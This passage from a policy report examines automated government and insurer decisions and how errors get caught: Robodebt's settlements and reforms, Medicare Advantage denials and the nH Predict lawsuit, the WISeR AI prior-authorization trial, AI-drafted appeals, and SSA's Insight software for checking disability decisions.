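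The same month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action. In 2020 the government settled the class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. This helped people who had never complained, which more than 400 tribunal rulings had not done, although the rulings included the same legal objection that the government conceded in *Amato*.

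### Repayment and compensation

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement in which the government agreed to repay the A$751 million it had collected and to pay a further A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. The government established a Royal Commission in August 2022, which published thousands of documents about Robodebt. The government had not disclosed many of these documents in the class action. In 2024 two members of the class used them to seek an appeal, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

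The two sides reached a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments. Most people who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. People who repaid nothing, or whose corrected debt was at least as large as the sum they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Close relatives and partners can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to the recipient's death. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

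These terms are much better than those the Horizon claimants got in *Bates*, where legal and funding costs took about four-fifths of the settlement. The Australian funder receives A$35 million, about 7% of the compensation, and the government separately pays up to A$73.5 million for lawyers and administration. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at over A$2.4 billion, far more than it had hoped to save.

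Only about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, compared with the 433,000 who had false debts. Some may never have seen the notices, which the government sent by mail, email, text message or to an online inbox, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Others may have wanted nothing more to do with Centrelink. Any money left over goes back to the government. The government has records of whom it pursued and how much it took, and the A$1,750 payment requires no further evidence. It could have offered to pay those people automatically and required registration only for larger claims and for people it could not trace.

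### Publishing rulings and making agencies follow them

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. Its founding law requires it to publish decisions with a significant conclusion of law or significant implications for government policy, including first-tier benefits decisions. The Royal Commission had found no discernible reason for the old tribunal to keep such decisions private. A legal aid lawyer could now find a ruling like Carney's and use it for the next client, and a journalist could report it. Publication is probably the most valuable of the enacted reforms and costs very little. It will help people without lawyers less, unless someone tells them the decision exists.

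The department could tell the tribunal about such a ruling, but it still does not normally take part in first-tier cases. Legal advocates generally like this arrangement because recipients find a hearing without the department less intimidating. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, from the official body that oversees this area of law, says that a government department, as a "model litigant", must act fairly in litigation and help a tribunal reach its decision. The Royal Commission said this included telling the tribunal about an earlier decision that questioned the legality of Robodebt. The paper also says that under the new law, an absent department's statutory duty to assist covers only required steps, such as supplying documents.

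That seems a step backwards. The tribunal can order the department to participate, but a member who has not heard of the earlier ruling has little reason to do so. The separate model-litigant rules still apply, but only the Attorney-General can enforce them, so a recipient can't win her case by showing that the department broke them. A simple improvement would be to require the department to include, with the documents in every case, a list of tribunal and court rulings that rejected the same method.

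A new Guidance and Appeals Panel can also decide important questions for the tribunal. Other members must consider its decisions in similar cases but don't have to follow them. Benefit recipients can't apply to the panel. Only the tribunal's president can send it a benefits case, and members and staff are supposed to alert the president to suitable ones. Having the tribunal look for these cases itself is a sensible safeguard for people who would not recognise an important legal question in their own case. It could still fail as the old department's monitoring did, because it depends on somebody noticing a pattern in thousands of cases.

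None of this helps if the agency ignores the ruling. Under the Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (June 2026), an agency that disagrees with a decision about the law can appeal, ask for the decision to be put on hold, or pause other affected cases while an appeal is under way. Otherwise it must apply the law as the court or tribunal has stated it.

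The Council issued this statement because agencies were still resisting rulings. In one case about income apportionment, another way of assigning earnings to benefit periods, an agency appealed a tribunal's ruling and paused the affected cases. If a person still wanted a decision, the agency applied the interpretation the tribunal had just rejected. In a separate case, an agency announced that it would not follow a court's interpretation and would continue its existing practice until it won on appeal.

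If the department had accepted this rule in 2017, it would have had to stop averaging or appeal Carney's rulings. Either would have been better for recipients. But the statement is guidance about existing law and creates no penalty. Parliament could give it more force by requiring an agency, within a fixed time after such a ruling, either to appeal or to notify everyone whose debt depends on the rejected method. This duty would help people who had never heard of the case.

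An agency could also avoid a ruling by settling. In recent years, about four in five second-tier benefits cases ended without a tribunal decision, often by agreement. Carney warned Parliament that departments could use mediation to keep adverse rulings from becoming public. Banning settlement would be a mistake because it is often good for recipients, who get their money sooner. Agencies could instead publish a short anonymous note of the legal objection each time they cancel a disputed debt. The Council's wider inquiry into benefits appeals was due by 30 June 2026 but was still unfinished a month later, according to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026).

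### Paying for a test case

A test case is a lawsuit brought mainly to settle a legal question that affects many people. The Australian Taxation Office has a programme that pays some taxpayers' legal costs in such cases. The Royal Commission did not recommend an equivalent for benefits cases and asked the government only to take account of the public-interest work of legal aid services when it next considered their funding.

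A fund for test cases could have worked in 2017, even though the people who won had no reason to appeal. It could have backed the people in the 114 cases where the tribunal accepted averaging, because they had lost and could have appealed to the second tier. Most presumably had no lawyer to tell them that other members were deciding the same question differently. If a test case had cost A$500,000 (an invented figure), the government could have paid for a hundred for about 2% of what Robodebt eventually cost.

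Masterton's case shows that the government can end a test case by cancelling the debt. The fund would therefore need courts to be able to answer the legal question anyway when the same method affects other people. It would also need a way to find cases. BRQ, a Queensland legal service that has provided duty lawyers at the tribunal for more than 15 years, wants the government to fund such lawyers across Australia and offer one to everyone who appeals. Duty lawyers mainly help individuals, but one who saw the same calculation in ten files a week would be well placed to recognise a test case.

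### Rules for automated decisions

The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain in plain language where they used automated decisions, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A new or existing body would monitor and audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

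Australia still had no such law in late 2026. In July the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require risk assessments, explanations for affected people and human accountability. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own rules, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists no stage after 7 September.

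Transparency rules might have made averaging easier to challenge in 2015, before the first demands went out. They would have helped less later, because the calculation was simple enough for a newspaper to explain and critics were attacking it publicly by the end of 2016. The critics had no way to make the government stop. The proposed audit body would therefore be much more useful if it could suspend an automated system, or take the agency to court, without waiting for an affected person to complain.

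The Australian government stopped imposing some severe automated penalties on jobseekers more than two years ago because of faulty software and failures to implement welfare policy correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government confirmed the penalties would resume, with changes to the software and better staff training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

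## Medicare Advantage denials and the few patients who appeal

Michigan and Australia demanded back money they had already paid, whereas a health insurer can refuse before it pays. A patient who wins her appeal two months later may have gone without treatment until then. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, insurers denied 4.1 million requests for care in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed about one denial in nine and won four-fifths of those appeals. That win rate covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong.

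### Approval before treatment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, pays doctors and hospitals for the care they provide. A Medicare Advantage insurer instead receives a set amount for each member, so it generally keeps more when members use less care. One way to limit care is prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of members need approval for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Since 2024, insurers have not been allowed to apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does.

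Insurers denied 7.7% of requests in full or in part. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, had the highest denial rate at 12.8%, but it also required fewer requests, about 1.0 per member compared with an average of 1.7. That works out to about 13 denials per 100 members for both UnitedHealth and Medicare Advantage as a whole, so the denial rate alone makes UnitedHealth look stricter than it may be.

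A Senate investigation found that between 2019 and 2022 the largest insurers denied post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay, at much higher rates than other services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The regular data do not separate denials by type of care. Insurers can also approve a nursing stay and then stop paying partway through, and some use software to help plan when the stay should end.

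### How nH Predict estimates a nursing stay

The best-known program of this kind is nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of earlier patients to estimate how much therapy she will need and when she can leave the nursing facility.

Such a forecast can be accurate on average and wrong for many individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 similar patients were ready to leave by day 17 and a quarter needed more than 25 days. Day 17 would be a sensible date for planning, but an insurer that stopped paying that day would stop too early for about 500 of them. A forecast made at admission also can't account for later events, such as an infection or a second fall.

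Using the forecast as a cut-off could also distort the data. Patients tend to go home when the insurer stops paying, whether or not they have recovered. If their stays enter the database as ordinary 17-day stays, later forecasts will seem more accurate than they are.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man, was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and was receiving physical therapy by early July. UnitedHealth then stopped covering his care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that appeals were submitted on his behalf and that the plan did not cover the care he received after the denial. His family says it paid about $150,000 before he died in 2023. His estate and other patients or their families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

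The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals", according to the complaint quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. They also allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from nH Predict's forecasts. UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make coverage decisions, which it says it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It describes nH Predict as a guide for telling families and facilities what care a patient may need.

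Both descriptions could be partly true. A doctor may sign every denial, but the forecast may still effectively determine most of them if the doctor has little time or managers expect stays to match it. The best evidence would be records of how often doctors departed from the forecast and what happened when they did. A family appealing one denial has no realistic way to get those records.

The court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the court allowed disclosure because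 the plaintiffs were asking whether the insurer had kept that promise (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

UnitedHealth has since added a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). By then the court had not certified a class or decided whether the allegations were true.

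Even a final judgment may not show how many denials were mistaken, because the court could decide the case on whether software made decisions the contract reserved for clinicians, without ruling on whether those decisions were medically sound. If the court lets the public see the documents from the March order, they could be more useful to other patients than the judgment.

### The arithmetic of appeals

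KFF's 2024 figures are the newest that include an appeal rate. The counts below follow from its rounded total of 4.1 million denials.

| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or doctor did not appeal | 3,628,500 | 88.5% |
| Insurer reversed the denial, fully or partly | 380,500 | 9.3% |
| Insurer upheld the denial | 91,000 | 2.2% |
| Total | 4,100,000 | 100% |

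Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed, but only 11.5% of denials led to an appeal. Multiplying the two gives 9.3%, the share of all denials that appeals showed to be wrong. For the rest, let u be the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong:

share of all denials that were wrong = 0.093 + 0.885 × u

The total ranges from 9.3% if every unappealed denial was correct (u = 0) to 97.8% if every one was wrong (u = 1). As a share of all 52.8 million requests, these bounds are 0.7% and 7.6%.

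Even this range assumes that insurers decided every appeal correctly. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial only because the first request lacked a document. The original denial may then have been reasonable, so the true figure could be below 9.3%. It could also be above 97.8%, because an insurer can wrongly uphold its own denial. This calculation would count the denials that Lokken appealed without success as correct, although his estate is suing over them.

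Anyone who wants a narrower range must make an assumption about who appeals. Suppose people are k times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one. Then

odds that a denial was wrong = odds of winning an appeal ÷ k

The odds of winning were 80.7 to 19.3, or about 4.2 to 1.

| Likelihood of appealing a wrong denial, compared with a correct one | Implied share of all denials that were wrong |
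|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% |
| Equally likely | 81% |
| 5 times as likely | 46% |
| 20 times as likely | 17% |

The same overturn rate could therefore come from a system that is nearly always wrong when it denies care or from one that is usually right.

### Stronger cases or more help

A high k is plausible because doctors' offices handle many appeals. Their staff know the coverage rules and have little reason to spend an hour on a case they expect to lose. The patients they help would then have much stronger cases than those who don't appeal.

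But whether people appeal also depends on whether they have help. A woman whose daughter is a nurse may appeal when a man with dementia who lives alone does not, even if his case is stronger. If appeals depended only on help, unappealed denials would be wrong about as often as appealed ones. They might be wrong more often if the sickest patients have the strongest claims but are the least able to pursue them.

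The data are mixed on whether people with strong cases appeal first. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for a few services, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 64% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 20% of denials and won 26% of the appeals. We would expect this higher success rate where fewer people appeal if those with strong cases appeal first. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, 51%. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so it may not be a fair comparison.

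The newer figures, for 2025, are even harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* uses data from insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members. These insurers denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to *Where prior authorization stands*, a summary by the trade publication Becker's. The lower overturn rate might reflect differences between the two datasets, or it might mean that first decisions improved, people with weaker cases started to appeal, or insurers became stricter on appeal. Insurers did not have to publish the number of requests behind each percentage, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for 2025.

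### The alleged 90% error rate

The *Lokken* complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those 18 reversals show that at least 0.18% of denials were wrong. The other 9,980 denials were never appealed, so the share that were wrong could be as high as 99.98%.

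The low appeal rate helps the plaintiffs explain why an insurer might keep using a bad tool, but it also makes the 90% figure almost useless as a measure of the tool's accuracy. The figure also describes denials rather than the tool's forecasts. To measure nH Predict's errors, a researcher would have to compare its predicted discharge dates with the dates when patients were medically ready to leave, including patients whose care the insurer never cut short.

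### Random audits of denials

Reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials could supply the missing number. Suppose independent doctors examined 1,000 of them and found that 30% were wrong. Putting 0.30 into the equation gives an error rate of about 36% for all denials, with a sampling error of roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. That estimate would be far more useful than a range from 9% to 98%, and the review would require 1,000 medical records but no action by the patients.

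In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a similar audit of 250 prior authorization denials, randomly sampled from those that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For that to fit the 2024 overturn rate, people would have to be about 28 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one. The two measures differ somewhat, since an appeal often adds documents missing from the first request. Still, the audit suggests that the overturn rate greatly exaggerates the share of denials that were wrong when issued.

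If the audit's 13% error rate held for the 4.1 million denials in 2024, about 533,000 would have been wrong, more than all the denials that insurers reversed on appeal. The audit's sample was small, however, and dates from before much of the recent growth in AI. Medicare could repeat the audit every year with separate samples for each large insurer and for nursing stays, much as the Social Security Administration samples its disability decisions to check their quality.

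Audits would also provide a better basis for penalties. KFF mentions a proposal in Congress to penalise insurers whose denials are too often overturned on appeal. An insurer could avoid that penalty by rejecting more appeals, which would leave patients worse off. It would have much less control over the results of an audit based on an independent sample.

### Automatic review after a failed appeal

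If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. This safeguard removes a step where tired or confused people would otherwise give up.

Automatic forwarding applies only after somebody makes the first appeal. In 2024, insurers fully upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal, so forwarding would have covered roughly 2% of all denials, plus the disputed part of any partial reversal. Sending every unappealed denial to a reviewer would cost about $726 million a year at a hypothetical $200 per case. Medicare could start with the denials where a mistake does the most harm, such as those that end a nursing stay against the advice of the patient's doctor.

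Patients in that position have a faster appeal that goes straight to an outside reviewer. But the notice may arrive only two days before coverage ends, leaving about a day to ask for the review. Someone who stays in the facility and then loses the appeal has to pay for the extra days, so even a patient with a good case may decide to go home.

### WISeR and payment for denials

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced AI-assisted prior authorization into traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through 2031. In each state, a technology company reviews requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate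 Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the program one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

CMS has a reasonable case for checking these services, which it considers vulnerable to fraud and waste. An earlier prior authorization programme for ambulance transport saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. What is unusual about WISeR is how the companies earn their money. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, the payment for each qualifying denial is

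regional average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional average is what Medicare normally spends when a patient has the service. The discount removes the share of claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed.

If a procedure costs $10,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with good quality scores earns $2,250 for denying it, and a company with the worst scores earns $2,025. Neither earns anything for an approval. A company earns the same for a wrong denial as for a correct one, but it loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if somebody wins an appeal.

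CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections. CMS audits the companies' decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company bears its own costs for each new review. Resubmission is a better remedy than most in the earlier cases, because the company is supposed to answer within three days and the patient doesn't have to do anything. But it works only if the doctor's office has time and thinks the case is worth another attempt.

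A formal appeal is much harder. It becomes available only after the doctor has provided the service and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). Few clinics will implant an expensive device after Medicare has refused to approve it, and few patients can promise to pay if the appeal fails. DLA Piper adds that earlier Medicare audits by contractors on contingency fees led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals. WISeR, by contrast, may produce few appeals because the patient never gets the treatment.

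### Results from the first year

In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician reviewed those that failed, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). These figures cover a short period in one state. Records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high denial rate does not prove error.

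The records are clearer about notice and delay. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. It had learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and it asked Virtix about letters that were blank or incomplete. A doctor who gets a blank letter can't tell which document to send with the next request. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and the Arizona company said its clinical reviews had not suffered.

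A month before the trial launched, the Ohio contractor told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Doctors there still complained of long waits, and one reported patients crying in pain. Hospitals surveyed in Washington said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous".

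These complaints reached CMS within weeks, while the Post Office and the Australian government took much longer to respond to theirs. One reason is that a denial also costs the doctor or hospital money, so the patient has an ally with staff, records and a motive to object. But the ally's interests differ slightly from the patient's, and a hospital may complain about delays that affect hundreds of procedures without pursuing one patient's denial. Hanson notes that the letters don't show how individual patients fared or whether anyone lost care they needed.

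WISeR may not last long enough to provide better evidence. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against considering a repeal. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the programme.

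### Clinicians who sign the denials

Under WISeR, a clinician must review every prior authorization denial made on medical grounds. This is better than the review Michigan's consultant proposed, because the extra work falls on denials. The review seems to matter, since the approval rate in Texas rose from 62% to 84%, which means physicians approved about 58% of the requests that had failed at first.

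The clinicians still work for a company that earns money only from denials, and published figures don't include how long they spend on each file. CMS could test the clinicians by secretly adding requests that meet the coverage rules but that the software recommends denying. The share they approve would show whether they were reading the file or following the recommendation. CMS could also remove the reward for denying by paying the companies a fixed fee for each review, as it already pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews.

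### AI-drafted appeals

Patients can use AI too, through several services that read a denial letter and medical records, look up the insurer's rules and draft an appeal in minutes. One of them, Claimable, charges about $40 and has reported winning more than 80% of its appeals. Medicare Advantage patients as a group won 80.7% of theirs in 2024. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Claimable chooses which conditions it handles and many of its customers have other kinds of insurance. But without a comparison group, Claimable's success rate can't show that its software improved anyone's chances.

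A good test would offer the tool to a random half of the people who receive a denial and count how many in each half eventually get the care. The tool may help mainly by increasing the number of appeals rather than their quality. Suppose such tools doubled the appeal rate to 23% and the additional appeals succeeded only 40% of the time. Insurers would reverse about 189,000 more denials a year, but the share of appeals that succeed would fall from 81% to 60%, which could be misread as a sign that the tools had made things worse.

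A patient still has to open the letter, realize she can appeal, and get her records, so the people most likely to use these tools may be those who would have appealed without them. Doctors' offices could use the tools to help other patients appeal. A doctor can appeal a denial of prior authorization on a patient's behalf and already has the records. Software could draft an appeal the day each denial arrived, and the doctor would only have to check it, remove anything the AI had invented, and decide whether to send it.

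## Social Security disability hearings without an opposing lawyer

In most of the earlier cases, an institution relied on an opponent to catch errors, and no capable opponent appeared. The US disability system is meant to work without an opponent. The government sends no lawyer to a disability hearing, so the judge must look for both the strengths and weaknesses of a claim. Staff at the Social Security Administration (SSA) check a sample of the judges' decisions, including some that nobody appealed, using software called Insight that searches decisions for mistakes.

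### A judge who investigates both sides

A claimant applies to a state office, which decides whether she is disabled. If it refuses, she can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an SSA employee with strong job protection. After that, she can go to the Appeals Council, SSA's internal appeal body, and finally to a federal court. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus Medicare, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

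The judge takes up to five questions in order and stops when one of them settles the case.

1. Is she doing substantial paid work? If so, she is not disabled.
2. Does she have a severe medical impairment that will last at least a year or end in death? If not, she is not disabled.
3. Is it as severe as a condition on SSA's official list? If so, she is disabled.
4. Could she still do a job she has done before? If so, she is not disabled.
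5. Could she do any other work, given her limitations, age, education and experience? If not, she is disabled.

The judge also has a duty to develop the record, which means gathering the evidence needed to answer these questions even if the claimant doesn't know what to ask for. A judge might request missing hospital records, order a medical examination, call an expert on jobs, or ask the claimant how long she can stand. A disability judge who asked nothing further after hearing about a broken back, as Michael Turner's judge did, would be neglecting this duty.

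In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four U.S. Supreme Court justices called Social Security proceedings "inquisitorial rather than adversarial" and wrote that the judge at the hearing must investigate the facts and develop the arguments for and against granting benefits. The government argued that Sims could not raise some of her arguments in court because she had not raised them before the Appeals Council. The Court ruled for her by five votes to four, so she kept her arguments, unlike the man in the dog-custody case. Justice Thomas wrote the opinion, and he later objected in *Turner* to a court considering safeguards that neither party had argued for. His two positions are consistent if the official is responsible for identifying the issues in a disability hearing, while the parties are responsible for doing so in court.

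Under this arrangement, both mistaken awards and mistaken refusals can go unchallenged. A critic writing for the Cato Institute in 2012 complained that a claimant can appeal a refusal but the government can't appeal an award, and that the government has no lawyer until a case reaches a district court. Nobody at the hearing has a reason to expose a weak claim. By the same account, about 80% of applicants had lawyers, so roughly one in five had only the judge to find any flaw in a refusal.

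### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

The Appeals Council's staff read a sample of unappealed decisions to see whether the facts and the law support them. Since the 2011 fiscal year, they have also checked randomly selected awards before SSA pays any money, and the Council can reverse an award or send it back to a judge. In *How Much of What Quality?*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised an earlier version of SSA's review because it noted only fairly clear errors and came too late to correct wrong awards. Checking before payment fixes the timing, but only for the few awards that staff check. They checked 1.6% of awards in the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

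A check on that scale corrects very few individual mistakes. Reviewers would read 16 of every 1,000 awards, so if 100 of those 1,000 were wrong (an invented figure), they would probably find one or two of the errors. A random sample is more useful for measuring how often judges make mistakes and why. SSA's own review found that 22% of judges' decisions in 2011 contained errors or were otherwise inadequate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Opening Statement at PSI Hearing on Social Security Disability Programs*. As with the false quotations in the *Fivehouse* brief, a badly reasoned decision may still reach the right result, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how many claimants got the wrong result.

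*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal advisory body, explains why SSA can't learn the same thing from appeals. Awards are almost never appealed, and research cited in the report on veterans' claims found errors about as often in unappealed decisions as in decisions in general. SSA's judges also learned surprisingly little from appeals. By the early 2000s, the agency had noticed that the reasons for returning cases to them hardly changed from year to year.

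The Appeals Council's office then began recording those reasons as data. It charted the most common errors in each hearing office and found that nearly all were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually worked but occasionally failed. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) credits this analysis with significant improvements in quality and consistency. Ray helped run the office, so this is a participant's account.

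In a project that went further than sampling, the office's analysts trained a model to predict which waiting claims would succeed, so that staff could take those first. They later used it to look for claims that SSA had dismissed on procedural grounds but would otherwise have granted. The model predicted too many awards, marking 10% of cases as likely to succeed when only about 3% normally did. But a claimant who had missed a deadline and given up would not have known to ask for this search.

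### How Insight checks a decision

Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer who became an analyst, developed the Insight software. In a hearing office, a judge usually gives instructions to a writer, who drafts the decision. The writer can then use Insight to check the draft for about 30 kinds of problem. Appeals Council analysts use it on decisions that judges have already issued.

Suppose a draft decision denies benefits under a rule for people younger than 50. Insight finds the rule in the text and gets the claimant's date of birth from SSA's case system. If she turned 50 during the period the decision covers, Insight displays a warning and a link to the policy. Applying the wrong age rule can change the outcome, because SSA's tables direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on age, education, work experience and physical capacity.

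Insight also checks for contradictions about work. Suppose the draft says that a woman can lift no more than ten pounds but could return to her warehouse job. Insight extracts her limitations and compares them with the job's classification in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, as Engstrom and Ho (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. If the job requires heavier lifting, the writer gets a warning. However, the dictionary dates from 1991, so a draft can agree with it and still be wrong about what the job involves now.

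Insight doesn't recommend an outcome, and the writer or analyst decides what to do about a warning. It analyzes the decision and some basic case data, but not the medical evidence. If the judge never requested the scan that shows a damaged spine, the decision may be consistent but still wrong. The Default Assistant in Los Angeles has a similar limit. Insight can't show a disability judge that missing evidence exists, though she can at least obtain it herself.

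### Whether Insight reduces errors

SSA studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every Appeals Council analyst could use Insight. These analysts review judges' decisions and recommend what the Council should do. A senior colleague can send their work back if it isn't good enough.

| Measure | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded in each judge's decision | 0.9 | 0.7 |
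| Cases sent back to the analyst | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished a case 4.7 days sooner. In a second study, which covered two types of warning, more than 86% of the warnings were correct.

Engstrom and Ho point out that analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the better results may reflect more motivated analysts. The figures measure the analysts' work and don't show how many claimants got a different result. The 86% also leaves out errors that trigger no warning. One employee told the inspector general's auditors about a decision with several legal errors, none of which Insight had found.

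The evidence from hearing offices is weaker. SSA introduced Insight at five sites in September 2017 and took a year to reach every office, so it could have compared offices that had the software with those still waiting. But it recorded too little for the auditors to tell whether drafts had improved or whether the Appeals Council was returning fewer cases. Of 70 hearing office users the auditors surveyed, seven said Insight made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. Slower work may be an improvement if writers are using the extra time to fix mistakes.

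The auditors also found that SSA's policy office had never reviewed the warnings to confirm that they matched agency policy. A mistaken warning could lead writers across the country to make the same error. SSA agreed to have the office review the warnings.

Even so, Insight was probably worth the money. SSA had spent about $3.4 million on it by 2019, roughly the lifetime benefits of 13 successful claimants. By then, though, SSA required writers to run Insight on fully favourable decisions but not yet on refusals. That made some sense, because nobody appeals an award, but it gave less protection to claimants who had no lawyer to read their refusals. SSA could also run the software over old, unappealed refusals and have a person read those with the most serious warnings.

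### The same claim before different judges

Engstrom and Ho report that in one region in 2018, one judge granted 8% of cases and another granted 98%. SSA assigns cases randomly within each office, and judges' grant rates differ by far more than chance would produce. Consistency checks like Insight's can do little about this, because two judges could disagree about how much pain a claimant is in, write careful decisions that follow every policy, and reach opposite results.

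This may also explain why critics on both sides think the system favours the other. The Cato Institute's critic saw a bias towards applicants. *Federal Courts Find Social Security’s Adjudication Process Flawed* (2023), a statement by NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, said the system was "tilted against" claimants and cited how often federal judges fault the agency. Court appeals can't show how often SSA wrongly refuses people, but if SSA's judges differ this much, some are probably granting weak claims while others refuse strong ones. SSA could publish how often pairs of its judges disagree when they independently decide the same random sample of files.

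### Lawyers and time

Claimants with lawyers win more often, but this doesn't show how much the lawyers help. Lawyers usually earn a fee only if the claimant wins, so they have good reason to choose strong cases. Suppose 100 claimants have strong cases and win 70% of the time, another 100 have weak cases and win 30% of the time, and having a lawyer doesn't change either rate. If lawyers take 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, their clients will win 62% of the time and everyone else 38%.

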